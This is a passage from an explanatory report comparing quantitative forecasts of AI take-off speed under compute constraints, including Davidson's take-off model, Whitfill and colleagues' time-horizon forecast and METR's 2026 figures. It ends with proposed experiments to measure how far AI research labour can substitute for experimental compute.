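| 0.75 | Delays both AGI and superintelligence | 20 years | 5 years |

In all three cases, capacity growing 2.5-fold would be ready for superintelligence long before the software was. But physical capacity matters more when software improves faster. In Burtsev's scenario with much stronger feedback, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months, and with headroom of 2, the chips would delay superintelligence by almost four years.

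All these inputs are assumptions. Burtsev chose the hundredfold requirement and the growth rate as illustrations, and nobody knows how much compute AGI or superintelligence would need. With headroom of 2 and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the wait would fall to less than two years if better algorithms cut the requirement from 100 times to 10 times, and to zero if they cut it to 2 times.

### Two forecasts based on compute

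Davidson built an early formal model of take-off at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023. It calculates when developers will have enough compute to train AGI and how many copies they could then run. His *Takeoff speeds report* mainly measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of mental work and AI that could readily automate all of it, with each task weighted by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

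Davidson's model already included a strong physical bottleneck in the economy. If equipment and technology stayed fixed, even unlimited mental labour would raise world output only about fourfold. The production function above has the same limit when σ is two-thirds. Davidson therefore expected AI's capability and its economic effects to take off at different speeds. His best guess was that the economy would double a couple of times, with each doubling taking a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that later doublings would each take slightly more than half as long as the one before.

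A later forecast goes further and makes compute the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI completes half the time. It had doubled every seven months since 2019, while compute also grew steadily. From this and their assumption about algorithms, they derive that

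future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute / past growth of compute),

with all growth measured as continuous rates. If compute's growth rate halves, AI's time horizon takes twice as long to double.

OpenAI's plans implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will be able to succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For 80 per cent reliability, the predicted delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast can't be evidence against one.

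METR's figures for November 2026 show much faster progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons would reach a working month (about 167 hours) after 2.6 more doublings, which would take about ten months, until the autumn of 2027. Even if the growth rate halved immediately, they would reach it by the middle of 2028.

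Time horizons are growing nearly twice as fast as before, but growth in the world's AI computing capacity has not sped up, which is a problem for the assumption that only compute matters. AI assistance with research could explain the difference. So could reinforcement learning, which Davidson thinks made progress easier for a while, or the longer tasks that METR added to its tests. The forecast slowdown in compute growth hasn't begun, so its effect remains untested.

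### What the models imply

| Model | Main assumption about compute | Implication for take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, first estimate | Thinking easily replaces experiments | A take-off on fixed chips is possible if r is above 1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, second estimate | Thinking can't replace large experiments | Capability grows little faster than compute allows |
| Forethought | Chips become a serious limit only late in an explosion | 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year |
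| AI Futures Model with the result from Jaffe and Sherburn | Better judgement keeps saving compute at the recent rate | Median date for superintelligence is late 2028 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Chips are fixed, and each ECI point must add 15 per cent to research effort | Not self-sustaining at the estimated 9 per cent, though the feedback is strengthening |
| Burtsev, headroom of 2 | Superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI | About 16 years at his growth rate; about 4 at 2.5-fold growth if software is ready |
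| *Takeoff speeds report* | Equipment limits the economy more than it limits AI | Capability can take off much faster than the economy |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Algorithms improve only as experimental compute grows | Month-long tasks in 2033 |

These models are less independent than they appear in the table. Parker Whitfill worked on three of the studies, and Davidson's work influenced several of the others. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the value of experiments, because the companies that could measure it have published very little.

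### Measurements that would decide the question

AI companies could estimate σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment, as well as simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling is too small for managers to reliably tell different values of σ apart. In the production function, twice the labour makes research 1.33 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.47 times at 2.58. With 100 times the labour, research would be 2, 10 and 35 times as fast, respectively. Companies can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but they could run 100 times as many AI agents on a small project with a fixed allowance of chips for experiments.

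The project would have to produce methods that also work in large training runs. A company could take the ten best algorithms its agents found in small experiments and test each at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the scale. If most of the gains held at larger scales, researchers could rely on small experiments, and a shortage of chips would slow them much less. If most of the gains disappeared, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would look more realistic. The largest tests would be expensive, but companies already do something similar when they choose methods for their next model.

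Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. A company that spends well will give each input a share that reflects how much extra progress more of it would bring. If companies kept moving chips from experiments to AI researchers and progress didn't slow, that would be good evidence that AI researchers' thinking can replace experiments. If companies started moving chips back, they would probably have reached the limit that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate predicts.
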